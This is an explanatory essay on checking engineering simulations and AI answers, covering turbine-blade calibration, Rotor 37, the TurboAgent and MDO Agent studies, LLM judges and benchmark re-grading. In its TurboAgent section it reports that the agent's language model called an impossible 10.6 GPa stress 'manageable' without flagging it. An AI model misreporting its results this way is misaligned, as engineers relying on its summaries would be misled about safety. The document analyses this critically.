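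Some uncertainties carry over to every new use of the model, while others affect only the test. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories call the first kind "traveling" uncertainties. If the alloy's conductivity is poorly known, that adds uncertainty to the simulations of the test blade and every later blade of the same alloy. An error in the test rig's thermometer makes the model harder to assess, but it doesn't affect the simulation of the next blade.

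Engineers sometimes adjust a simulation until it matches the measurement. This is calibration, and the match no longer counts as a test. Any one of these changes would bring the wall model from 1,240 K down to the invented 1,215 K:

- reducing the gas-side coefficient by 11%, to about 2,670 W/m²K
- increasing the coolant-side coefficient by 16%, to about 5,240 W/m²K
- adding a cooling film with an effectiveness of about 0.06.

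A single temperature can't show which change is right, and the choice affects the model's predictions. If dirt later blocked the film holes, the third version would again predict 1,240 K, while the other two would still predict 1,215 K. A second measurement under different conditions, such as a lower coolant flow, would test the adjusted model and might help tell the versions apart.

Engineers can also leave the physical inputs alone and estimate the remaining gap separately. *Inverse Aerodynamic Design of Gas Turbine Blades using Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Ghosh, Anantha Padmanabha and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical model that adds a discrepancy term to the simulator's result. Fitting this term requires data from both the simulator and a more accurate source, but the two datasets don't have to cover the same points. The engineer can see how large the correction is, but can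 trust it only where the data support it.

### The Rotor 37 blind test

In a blind test, participants submit their simulations before they see the measurements. The International Gas Turbine Institute organised one in the early 1990s on NASA's Rotor 37, a compressor rotor with 36 blades, a tip speed of 454 m/s and a pressure ratio of about 2.1. The rotor ran alone in a uniform flow, so this was about the simplest test of its kind, but it was still difficult because strong shock waves interact with the boundary layer, the slow layer of gas next to the blade surface.

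Denton's *Lessons from Rotor 37* reviews the eleven blind results. Eight predicted the choking flow to within 0.5% of the measured 20.93 kg/s. This is a fairly easy test because the flow depends mostly on the size of the narrowest passage between the blades. Denton puts the accuracy at only about ±0.1 for the pressure ratio and ±2% for the efficiency. Most simulations gave too high a pressure ratio, and two were particularly far off.

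One of those two was Denton's own. Within 48 hours of seeing the measurements, he obtained much better agreement by lowering a limit in his turbulence model. He mentions this to show why a blind test is important. If the data had been available from the start, he could have made the same change before submitting, and the result would have looked like a successful prediction. The developer of the other program fixed a numerical mistake in how it approximated the viscous terms, which a manufactured solution might have revealed without any measurements.

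The efficiencies agreed better with the measurements, but Denton thinks this was largely because errors cancelled. About half of the loss came from the shock waves and the rest from the boundary layer. If a simulation made the boundary layer too thick, the gas moved faster after the shock and lost less energy in the shock, so the total loss barely changed. A correct efficiency was therefore weak evidence that the simulated flow was right. The pressures along the blade were a stricter test. The measured pressures dipped at about 15% of the blade's height, and no simulation reproduced this adequately.

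Users of the same program also got different results. Two participants ran one program with about 108,000 and 110,000 mesh points and got choking flows of 20.66 and 20.83 kg/s. This 0.8% difference is larger than the error of most other entries. The equations and the rotor were the same, so the difference came from the users' choices, such as where to put the mesh points.

Some of the disagreement came from the averaging method and the specified blade-tip gap rather than from the flow itself. The organisers had explained exactly how to average the results, but few participants followed the instructions, and the choice of method changed the calculated efficiency by about 2%. Participants also received a value of 0.356 mm for the gap between the blade tips and the casing, but the measured gap was about 0.40 mm, with some uncertainty. Denton's calculations showed that the size of this gap affects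 the pressure ratio, the efficiency and the flow.

These results are from 1994, and both computers and turbulence models have improved since then. But a new simulation of Rotor 37 wouldn't be a blind test, because TMBWG, a working group on turbulence models, provides the geometry and measurements online. A language model may have seen the measured values in training and could choose settings that are known to reproduce them. An evaluator needs unpublished measurements to test a language model's ability to predict.

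### Tests with turbine vanes

Rotor 37 tests how well a program simulates flow, but the sample answer depends on heat transfer. Two standard turbine tests are closer to that problem. One is the C3X, a vane with ten cooling channels along its length. Engineers measured both the vane's metal temperature and the heat transfer at its surface, so the results suit programs that simulate the gas and the metal together. If a program gets the metal temperature right but the heat transfer wrong, it probably contains errors that cancel out, much as they did in the efficiencies for Rotor 37.

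The LS89 is an uncooled vane that the von Karman Institute in Belgium tested in a cascade, a stationary row of identical vanes. The measurements include the gas-side heat transfer coefficient, one of the two inputs that most affect temperature in the wall model. This coefficient rises sharply where the boundary layer becomes turbulent, so a simulation that predicts this transition in the wrong place can be badly wrong over part of the surface, even if its average is close.

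Neither vane rotates, and the original C3X has no film cooling. A program that did well on both vanes would be more trustworthy for heat flow through a cooled wall, but applying it to a rotating, film-cooled blade would still be extrapolation.

### TurboAgent and its 130 compressor blades

Some systems based on language models run their own simulations and describe the results as validated. *TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that designs compressor rotors. The user specifies a mass flow, pressure ratio and efficiency in ordinary language. The language model, DeepSeek V3.2, plans the work and calls other programs. One generates a blade shape from 21 design variables, and a surrogate model estimates its performance in milliseconds. The system then tests selected blades with CFD and finite element analysis.

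Du and colleagues generated one blade for each of 100 random performance targets and 30 more for three selected targets. CFD converged for 124 of the 130 blades. They call this a design success rate of about 95%, although convergence shows only that the solver reached a solution.

They measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in one set of values that another set accounts for. A value of 1 means a perfect match.

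| Quantity | CFD and design target | CFD and surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Mass flow | 0.9775 | 0.9807 |
| Pressure ratio | 0.9795 | 0.9824 |
| Efficiency | 0.9158 | 0.9184 |

This is good agreement. An R² of 0.9158 means that the typical error is about 29% of the standard deviation of the efficiencies (√(1 − 0.9158) ≈ 0.29). But the same errors would give a lower R² if the efficiencies varied less, so an engineer would learn more from the errors in percentage points of efficiency.

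Du and colleagues report no rig measurements for any of these blades. Their "physical validation" compares calculations with each other, so it doesn't meet ASME's definition of validation. The generator and the surrogate also learned from the same database of blades. If CFD supplied the performance values in that database and overestimated every pressure ratio by 0.1, both would learn the same error, and R² would stay high. Measurements of the original rotor would help assess the CFD settings, although the new blades have different shapes.

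In a separate test, the language model used the surrogate to improve a design by 1.61% in efficiency and 3.02% in pressure ratio. Denton puts the accuracy of the Rotor 37 simulations at ±2% in efficiency and ±0.1, or about 5%, in pressure ratio. Modern CFD may be more accurate, and the difference between two similar blades can be more reliable than either value alone because some errors cancel. Still, confirming gains this small would require a rig test.

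The structural results have a much more obvious problem. In a complete design task, TurboAgent generated ten blades, selected four and recommended one with a peak stress of 10.6 GPa. Its summary describes this as "High but manageable stress" and within the limits of advanced compressor alloys, but the strongest common titanium alloys and steels fail at roughly 1 to 2 GPa. The other three selected blades had peak stresses of 3.95, 14.4 and 15.3 GPa, so all four would break if the numbers were right.

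A quick estimate suggests that the reported stresses are wrong. For a blade with a constant cross-section, the root stress formula gives at most ½ρv², where ρ is the density and v is the tip speed. For a steel blade with a density of 7,800 kg/m³ and Rotor 37's tip speed of 454 m/s, that is about 0.8 GPa. A stress of 10.6 GPa would require a tip speed of at least 1,650 m/s, almost five times the speed of sound in air at room temperature. Sharp corners and bending can raise the local stress above the formula's value, but are unlikely to raise it by a factor of 13. TurboAgent calculates stress on a rescaled copy of the geometry, so a mistake in scale or units is possible, although Du and colleagues don't discuss one.

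The study supports the fairly narrow claim that TurboAgent can quickly find blades whose simulated flow performance is close to a target, at least among variations of the rotor in its database. The whole process took about 30 minutes on 30 processor cores. The results don't show how a manufactured blade would perform. The recommendation also shows that the language model accepted an impossible stress without asking for a check.

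### The MDO Agent's turbine blade

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that created EngDesign, describe a system that comes closer to the sample question in *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models*. The MDO Agent proposes a design, writes code for a three-dimensional model, sets up a finite element analysis and then adjusts the dimensions. One of its tasks was to design a gas-turbine blade for an inlet temperature of 1,100 K, with an average surface temperature below 840 K and a mass below 10.80 kg.

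The system proposed five concepts, and experts accepted four. The rejected one used a tungsten alloy and replaced the internal cooling with an external spray. Guo and colleagues call this result an 80% "Pass@5" rate, but that term usually means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. The experts judged short outlines, such as an alloy combined with a type of cooling channel. Their approval means the ideas seemed reasonable, but it can't show that any of the blades would stay below 840 K.

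The MDO Agent then tried to build the three-dimensional model in five steps. It completed four within three attempts, but failed to place the film-cooling holes correctly. This is a serious failure for a cooled blade, because even a weak film made a large difference in the wall model.

For the finite element analysis, Guo and colleagues report how much of each step the system automated:

| Step | Automated |
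|---|---|
| Importing the model | 100% |
| Setting the material and type of physics | 100% |
| Selecting regions of the blade | 10% |
| Applying boundary conditions | 50% |
| Creating the mesh and setting up the solver | 100% |

These figures average 72%, and Guo and colleagues give about 70% for the whole workflow. The average counts each step equally, although the steps differ in difficulty and risk. People had to select most of the regions where the boundary conditions apply, and assigning the coolant's conditions to the wrong surface would be a silent error. Saving 70% of the work therefore doesn't remove 70% of the chances for a serious error, and an engineer who understands the cooling needs to do the remaining manual work.

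The system did somewhat better on a machine-tool column, a large part with a more regular shape, where it automated 82% of the analysis. The simulated column bent by 30.79 µm under load, exceeding the 25 µm limit. Finding that a design misses its target before anyone builds it is a good use of simulation. For the turbine blade, Guo and colleagues report neither a final temperature nor a measurement, so the study provides evidence about automation but little about whether the blade would work.

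A blade could be unsafe even if a correct simulation showed that it met the 840 K limit, because the limit applies to the average temperature. If 90% of the surface were at 820 K and 10% at 1,000 K, the average would be 838 K and the blade would pass. But the hot area would creep and oxidise much faster than the rest, and the blade could fail there. A safer requirement would also limit the temperature of the hottest point and consider each local temperature together with the stress at the same place. Checking that requirement on a real blade would involve measuring the temperature at several points, including those where the simulation predicts the highest values.

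## Using other language models as checkers

Measurements can take months to arrange, but a second language model can comment on the constructed sample answer within minutes. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Other ways of using a second model reveal different mistakes.

| Use | What the second model receives | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
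| Solve the problem afresh | The question only | It can't copy the first answer's mistakes | It may make the same mistakes on its own |
| Criticise one claim | The claim and the evidence for it | The user can check the reply | It covers only the claims the user asks about |
| Grade against a rubric | The answer and a list of criteria | It is fast and treats many answers alike | It misses whatever the rubric leaves out |
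| Compare several models | The question only | Differences show where to investigate | All the models may be wrong together |

### Solving the problem afresh

*Variation in Verification* (2025) distinguishes checkers that solve at least part of the problem themselves from checkers that only inspect the solution they are given. A checker that only inspects can detect a missing step, but it has no result of its own to compare with the answer.

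*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compares several warning signs of a wrong answer. One model answered each question and another served as the checker. The table gives the AUROC for each warning sign, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

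| Warning sign | General knowledge (MMLU) | Trivia with a source text (TriviaQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker, asked directly, doubts the answer | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.603 |
| The checker finds the answer's wording improbable | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.623 |
| The checker's own answer is different | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.898 |

Asking the checker "is this right?" was close to useless on two of the three tests, while comparing the two models' separate answers worked best on all three. The averages cover only pairs in which the checker was clearly more accurate than the first model, so when the two disagreed, the first model was usually wrong. If two equally accurate models disagree, the user knows only that at least one of them is wrong.

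The method in the middle row takes less computation because the checker only reads the answer and writes nothing. As it reads, it assigns each word or part of a word a probability based on the text before it. If it gives the two parts of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its "perplexity" is 1/√(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, which suggests an error. Across all pairs on MMLU, this measure had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty, which is low when the model is confidently wrong.

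The signal fails when both models have the same gap in knowledge. When Mistral-7B answered trivia questions and the similarly accurate Qwen-7B checked them, the AUROC for perplexity fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. All the models in the study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact values are weak evidence about current commercial models.

### How a checker takes over an answer's assumptions

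A language model generates its reply from all the text it is given, including the answer it is checking. If that answer states that the cooling effectiveness is 0.60, the model can easily accept 0.60 and check only whether the later numbers follow from it. The later numbers in the sample answer do follow from it. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes something similar in a theoretical argument, but does not present it as a finding.

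The closest evidence comes from *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), which describes a system that checks reasoning one step at a time. Saldivar and Slivinski tested whether GPT-5.5 could find errors in 95 generated proofs, each with one planted error, in 15 fields including physics, economics and engineering. GPT-5.5 either judged the whole proof at once or judged each step separately, comparing what the proof had established before and after that step.

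| Planted error | Found when judging the whole proof | Found when judging each step |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated assumption | 20 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

When the checker judged the proof as a whole, it missed 12 of the 32 unstated assumptions but only one arithmetic error. This fits the idea that a checker following an argument accepts its assumptions. Theoria's step judges also receive the full proof, so the improvement came from asking narrower questions, not from hiding the reasoning. The step-by-step version also used specialised instructions for each kind of step, and the test can't separate their effect from that of the before-and-after comparison.

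Checkers overlook missing steps in other tests too. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a cheaper checker of mathematical solutions made 13 errors when compared with GPT-5.4, and in 10 of them it accepted a solution that left out an important step. Detection also depends on how the user words the request, according to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025, since updated with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), which planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in reasoning about images.

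### What Theoria certifies and what it declines

Theoria rewrites an answer as a series of steps, each of which changes a list of established statements. Every change needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Language models then check whether the justification covers the entire change. If a step still fails after a limited number of repairs, the system does not certify the answer.

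For example, one step in the sample answer would go from "the paper reports a film effectiveness of 0.60" to "the blade's overall effectiveness is 0.60", with the citation as its justification. A judge should reject this step because the paper supports only the first statement.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested the full Theoria system on expert-level questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that covers many academic fields. They drew 200 questions at random, and 185 ran to completion. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key, and declined to certify the other 80.

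In the main count, 42.5% of the declined answers were wrong, about five times the 8.6% rate for certified ones. But the model that originally answered the questions got only 22 of the 80 declined ones wrong, or 27.5%, which lowers the ratio to about three. The other 58 original answers were right, so a declined answer is better treated as unresolved than as wrong.

Saldivar and Slivinski also give a more favourable figure of 105 correct certifications out of 105, arguing that the nine mismatches were defensible. This figure is too generous, because four model judges who reviewed the nine cases consistently agreed with the answer key on one and reached no clear overall verdict on six.

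Simpler judges were just as accurate as Theoria. Claude Opus and Codex, a system based on GPT-5.5, each gave every answer a single confidence score. Of the 105 answers each rated highest, 97 were correct for Claude Opus and 98 for Codex. Theoria's advantage is its record of steps, which an engineer can inspect. Theoria's results offer little evidence about engineering, because most of the answers it certified were in mathematics. It certified only one engineering answer, which was wrong according to the answer key.

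### Noticing an error and naming it

A checker can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with five datasets on medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a group of specialised subjects (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban). The datasets contain correct and flawed solutions, and experts marked or described the errors.

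Eight models from 2024 and 2025 had to judge whether each solution, or in some cases each sentence, was correct, and identify the error in the flawed ones. The table shows the best result on each of several tests, and these results did not all come from the same model. F1 combines the share of correct solutions that a model accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

| Test | Best F1 for the verdict | Errors identified by the best model | Errors identified in the comparison |
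|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | 79% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| University-level theorems | 0.87 | 87% | 91% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% (programmer) |
| Arguments with the right conclusion but faulty reasons | – | 40% | 26% (programmer) |

OpenAI's o3 was best overall at telling correct from flawed solutions, and it identified the most errors in medicine, science and programming. Claude models did well at identifying errors in legal answers, where GPT-4o and o3-mini did badly. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying the errors.

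An F1 of 0.80 on the science questions is only 0.13 higher than a checker would score by approving everything, because half of the solutions were correct. Even the best model failed to identify the first error in about 59 of the 191 flawed solutions. When o3 also received the correct solution, it found more errors, which suggests that a checker benefits from a reference. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

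The last row is the most relevant to the sample answer. When an argument reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, the best model identified the problem only 40% of the time. A metal temperature of 1,190 K is plausible for a modern blade, so the result alone would not lead a checker to question the effectiveness used to calculate it.

These figures also depend on another model's judgment, because a version of Claude Sonnet decided whether a model's description of an error matched the expert's. Claude Sonnet was also one of the models tested. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap between noticing an error and describing it correctly is still a reason to ask a checker exactly what is wrong. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), checkers were often more accurate than the models they checked, but accuracy ranged from 20% to 60% on questions that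 required combining several conditions.

A model's criticisms can be useful even if nobody fully trusts them. An earlier version of the study by Recchia and colleagues (2025) describes an experiment in which people checking summaries found about 50% more flaws when they could read a model's criticisms. Some researchers have two models argue for different answers before a judge. They hope that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, but Recchia and colleagues point out that a model may choose the answer easiest to defend over the one most likely to be right.

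### Grading against a rubric

An evaluator with thousands of answers can't discuss each one with a model, so a fixed rubric is more practical. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading with a rubric. The simplest put the instructions, rubric and answer into one prompt. The other four had a model rewrite the rubric, checked one item at a time, split the rubric into weighted criteria, or tuned the prompt automatically.

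The team tested these methods on school essays, biology answers, attempts to order DNA through a supplier's software, and replies to harmful requests. Experts had already graded all of them. The team also recruited non-expert graders, with three administrative assistants for the essays and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology for the biology answers. The next table shows the average distance from the experts' grades, scaled so the tests can be compared.

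| Grader | Essays | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with one prompt | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| Non-experts | 15.9% | 18.7% |

After the team adjusted for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was 3 percentage points on the essays and 1.5 points on the biology answers. Only the essay result was statistically significant. With three people per test, this is weak evidence that the model grades better than non-experts. GPT-4.1 was clearly cheaper, though, by a factor of more than a thousand.

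More elaborate methods often made the grading less accurate. On the replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with a single prompt, 23.5% with weighted criteria and 43.6% with a rewritten rubric. But checking one item at a time helped a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. These results are compatible with Theoria's, because dividing a rubric into criteria is different from dividing an argument into steps. The models in the RAND study are also at least a generation older than GPT-5.5.

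A model that checks answers better than non-experts may still check them less well than experts. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe how the UK's AI Security Institute graded long instructions for laboratory work. A model applied an expert's rubric ten times to each answer, and the institute used the median score. Experts then regraded a small sample of the answers that the model had rated feasible and lowered more than 70% of the scores.

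A common reason for the leniency was that the grader accepted a generic vector (a piece of DNA that carries a gene into a cell) when the rubric required a particular one by name. Taking the median of ten scores removes occasional outliers, but not leniency that affects every run. The grader also couldn't check facts and sometimes gave credit for content that wasn't in the answer. These results date from the time of o1-preview, so the 70% figure can't be used to estimate how often current graders are too lenient.

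### When several models agree

Language models can agree on a wrong answer because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. Their agreement may therefore add little evidence, just as ten people who read the same faulty thermometer provide little more evidence than one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges made errors on the same items. The average correlation between the errors of pairs of their ten judges was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. Even this modest correlation made the ten judges equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, and nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

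All nine of those judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. They also tended to be wrong in the same direction, as about half of the mistaken labels on those items were "contradiction", the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. A user relying on a unanimous vote would have had no warning of these errors.

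Choosing a checker from another developer only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models. More recently, Hossain and colleagues also found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a different kind of judging system made nearly all of its confident errors where ordinary language models also erred.

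Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels or disagreements about what the rubric means. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists disagreement between human graders and unstated conventions as possible causes, but can't distinguish their effects from those of shared training. The cause matters less to an engineer than to an evaluator, because two models that make the same mistake about film effectiveness will both approve the sample answer either way.

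When Theoria, Claude Opus and Codex all approved an answer, it was correct in 65 of 67 cases, a better rate than any of them achieved alone. But the three unanimously approved only 36% of the 185 answers. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest that Theoria makes different errors because it checks differently. The evidence for that is mixed, since Theoria shared two errors with Opus but four with Codex, the same number that Opus and Codex shared with each other.

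Hossain and colleagues recommend first grading a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis had ignored shared errors. An engineer with only one answer to check can't estimate these rates, but can give the second model evidence that the first didn't use, such as the full text of the cited paper.

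### Exact checks and their limits

Ordinary software can do some checks without a model, such as looking up a reference, searching a document for a number or repeating a calculation. It returns the same result every time, and if it makes a mistake, someone can find the rule responsible and correct it. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) argues that a model judge can hallucinate just as the model it is checking can. It proposes translating a model's reasoning about a program into a formal description and checking that with formal verification tools.

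The usual reply is that exact checks cover too little. Looking up permanent identifiers missed most of the faulty references in the test by Kim and colleagues, and EngTrace's numerical checks missed every misstated rule. Saldivar and Slivinski add that someone has to translate an informal problem into a formal one before a formal tool can check it, and that a mistake in the translation can lead the tool to produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

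The sample answer would pass every obvious exact check, because its source is real and its arithmetic is correct. Someone could write a rule that rejects film effectiveness in this formula, but only after recognising the problem.

Each side is right about a different question, so it makes sense to divide the work. Software can settle whether a source exists and whether the arithmetic is correct, and a model can then judge whether the source supports the claim. The best reference checker in Kim and colleagues' test worked much this way, and DeepFact's checking agent showed that a model can usefully judge support when it reads whole documents. A pass from the software should still mean only that those checks succeeded.

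### Asking about the sample answer

The following two prompts are illustrations, not tests of a real model. A broad question might be:

> Here is a calculation of a turbine blade's creep life. Please check whether it is correct.

The second model would probably recalculate 272 MPa, 1,190 K and 10,000 hours, note that 0.60 is a typical value, and approve the answer. It couldn't see how the paper defines that value unless it also searched for and read the paper. A narrow question supplies the definition:

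> A paper reports 0.60 for (gas temperature − adiabatic wall temperature) / (gas temperature − coolant temperature at the hole exit). A calculation uses this number as φ in the formula metal temperature = gas temperature − φ × (gas temperature − coolant temperature inside the blade). Write out the definition of φ that this formula requires, compare it with the paper's definition term by term, and list every difference.

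A good reply would list two differences, one in the wall temperature and one in the coolant temperature. The user can confirm both by reading the definitions, without trusting the second model. The user also does not need to suspect an error beforehand, because the same request works for any number that an answer takes from a source.

The user could also test the answer by giving several models the original question without the answer and asking each to solve it and list every value it had to assume. The lists would include cooling effectiveness, which the question doesn't supply. If three models assumed 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, their computed lives would differ widely, and the user would know which value to investigate. But the models might all assume 0.60 because it is a commonly quoted figure. They would then agree on 10,000 hours even though none had data on how well this blade is cooled.

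## Using human experts as checkers

Several language models might assume a cooling effectiveness of 0.60, but an engineer who has designed cooled blades would be more likely to ask how anyone could know the value without a drawing of the cooling passages.

### What an expert notices

A specialist reading the constructed sample answer could raise problems that the answer doesn't mention. Someone who works on blade cooling would want to know whether 0.60 describes the gas film or the metal, and whether the blade has film-cooling holes near the root. A materials engineer might know that colleagues distrust a particular set of creep data because all the specimens came from one casting. Either might point out that the answer ignores the stress from uneven temperature. A checker who only follows the answer line by line has little reason to raise these points.

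*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. A benchmark question asked for the lowest energy of a theoretical magnet to three decimal places, and set the strength of the coupling between neighbouring spins to 1. The expert who reviewed it noticed that the question didn't define the quantity that represents a spin. Physicists use two conventions, one with values twice as large as the other. The energy depends on the product of two neighbouring values, so the results differ by a factor of four. The question would look complete to most readers, much as "effectiveness" looks unambiguous in the sample answer.

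Experts can also grade answers to questions that have no answer key. AIP's *Evaluating generative AI for research using an open-ended benchmark* (2025) describes a test on atomic layer deposition, which builds a coating one atomic layer at a time. Researchers rated GPT-4o's answers to 70 open questions separately for quality, specificity, relevance and accuracy. The answers were mostly correct but weaker on the harder and more specific questions. In the NASA study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, five of the ten experts worried about plausible but wrong statements that would mislead a non-expert.

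### What reviewers miss in a few minutes

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading models failed. About 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. They spent an estimated three to five minutes on each question and didn't have to work through solutions that would take longer.

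Filtering for questions that models get wrong also selects questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers therefore need to check the remaining questions more carefully than they would ordinary exam questions.

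The research organisation FutureHouse later examined the biology and chemistry questions and concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. In a check by the benchmark's creators, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counted as disagreement. Across all subjects the figure was 15.4%.

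An expert's approval after a quick look means little more than that nothing seemed absurd. This applies to the blade concepts that experts accepted from the MDO Agent's short outlines. A reviewer's qualifications also don't help much if the question is outside their specialty. For example, someone with a doctorate in turbine aerodynamics may never have worked with creep data.

### Re-grading the physics benchmarks

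Ansari and colleagues wanted to know why leading models scored so poorly on physics benchmarks when physicists found them capable in practice. Professors and graduate researchers reviewed questions from six benchmarks and decided whether each apparent error came from the model, the grader, or a faulty question or answer key. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics take their questions mostly from existing exercises and examinations. Specialists wrote new questions for CMT-Benchmark (the theory of solids and liquids), CritPt (research problems) and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

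The table shows the causes, along with GPT-5.6 Sol's scores before and after correction. The scores are averages over four attempts, except the first CritPt score, which is an average over five.

| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Grader rejected a correct answer | Model error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
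| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |

Only 19 of the 308 cases (6%) were model errors. One PRISM-Physics question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave neither its speed nor the distance. PHYBench's grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal.

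Some answer keys had errors that a simple check would reveal. A question about the apparent angles between stars asked for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the key gave −√2. Since 1 − cos θ is never negative, the ratio can't be negative. The correct value is 2 − √2. A reviewer who follows a worked solution can easily miss the error, because the algebra was right until the last line.

One of the model's real errors resembled the fault in the sample answer. In three of four attempts at one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol took a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. The paper was correct, but the sign didn't apply to the question.

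### How much the corrected scores can show

Removing faulty questions could explain the whole score increase on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, but only a small part of the increase on PHYBench. For Humanity's Last Exam, the team removed all 86 faulty physics questions, leaving 116 of 202. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers, which would be 82% of the remaining questions if none of those answers were to removed questions. Removing 13 questions from PHYBench could have raised the score only from 26.5% to about 30%, so nearly all of that increase came from better grading.

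The official CritPt solutions weren't available, so the reviewers derived their own. The model scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed questions before anyone repaired them. Most of the change from 32.3% therefore came from the new solutions, the different grading and the smaller set of questions.

For the first four benchmarks in the table, the team reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. They could therefore find correct answers that had been marked wrong, but not wrong answers that had been marked correct because the answer key had the same error. As a result, the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

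The reviews also varied in how independent they were. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, reviewers were told to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. This makes them less likely to accept someone else's reasoning uncritically, but each question had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools. If a tool made the same mistake as the tested model, the reviewer's solution could contain it too.

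On the other four benchmarks, physics PhD students saw the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by AI. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and agreed on the cause in 140 cases. A third review settled the other 56. In 34 of those, both students had judged that the model was not at fault and disagreed only about whether the question or the grader was. In the other 22, or 11% of the questions with two reviews, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault.

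### Re-examining Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several language models also attempted each question repeatedly, which showed where their answers differed from the answer key. Internal experts confirmed a question only if they found no fault in its wording or answer.

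In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for each question that seemed fixable. Internal experts then chose between the proposals or combined them, keeping the reasoning the question was supposed to test. They left a question uncertain if they lacked the evidence or expertise to decide.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
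| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Some of the revisions in the middle row changed only the explanation, so 46% is not the share of keys that were wrong. On questions with a new wording or answer, models gained 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Over the full set of text questions, the gains were about 8 to 12 points. These gains imply that roughly a quarter of the text questions had a changed wording or answer.

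Language models also suggested some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but they may have changed a few answer keys to match mistakes that several models share, which would raise the models' scores without making the benchmark more accurate.

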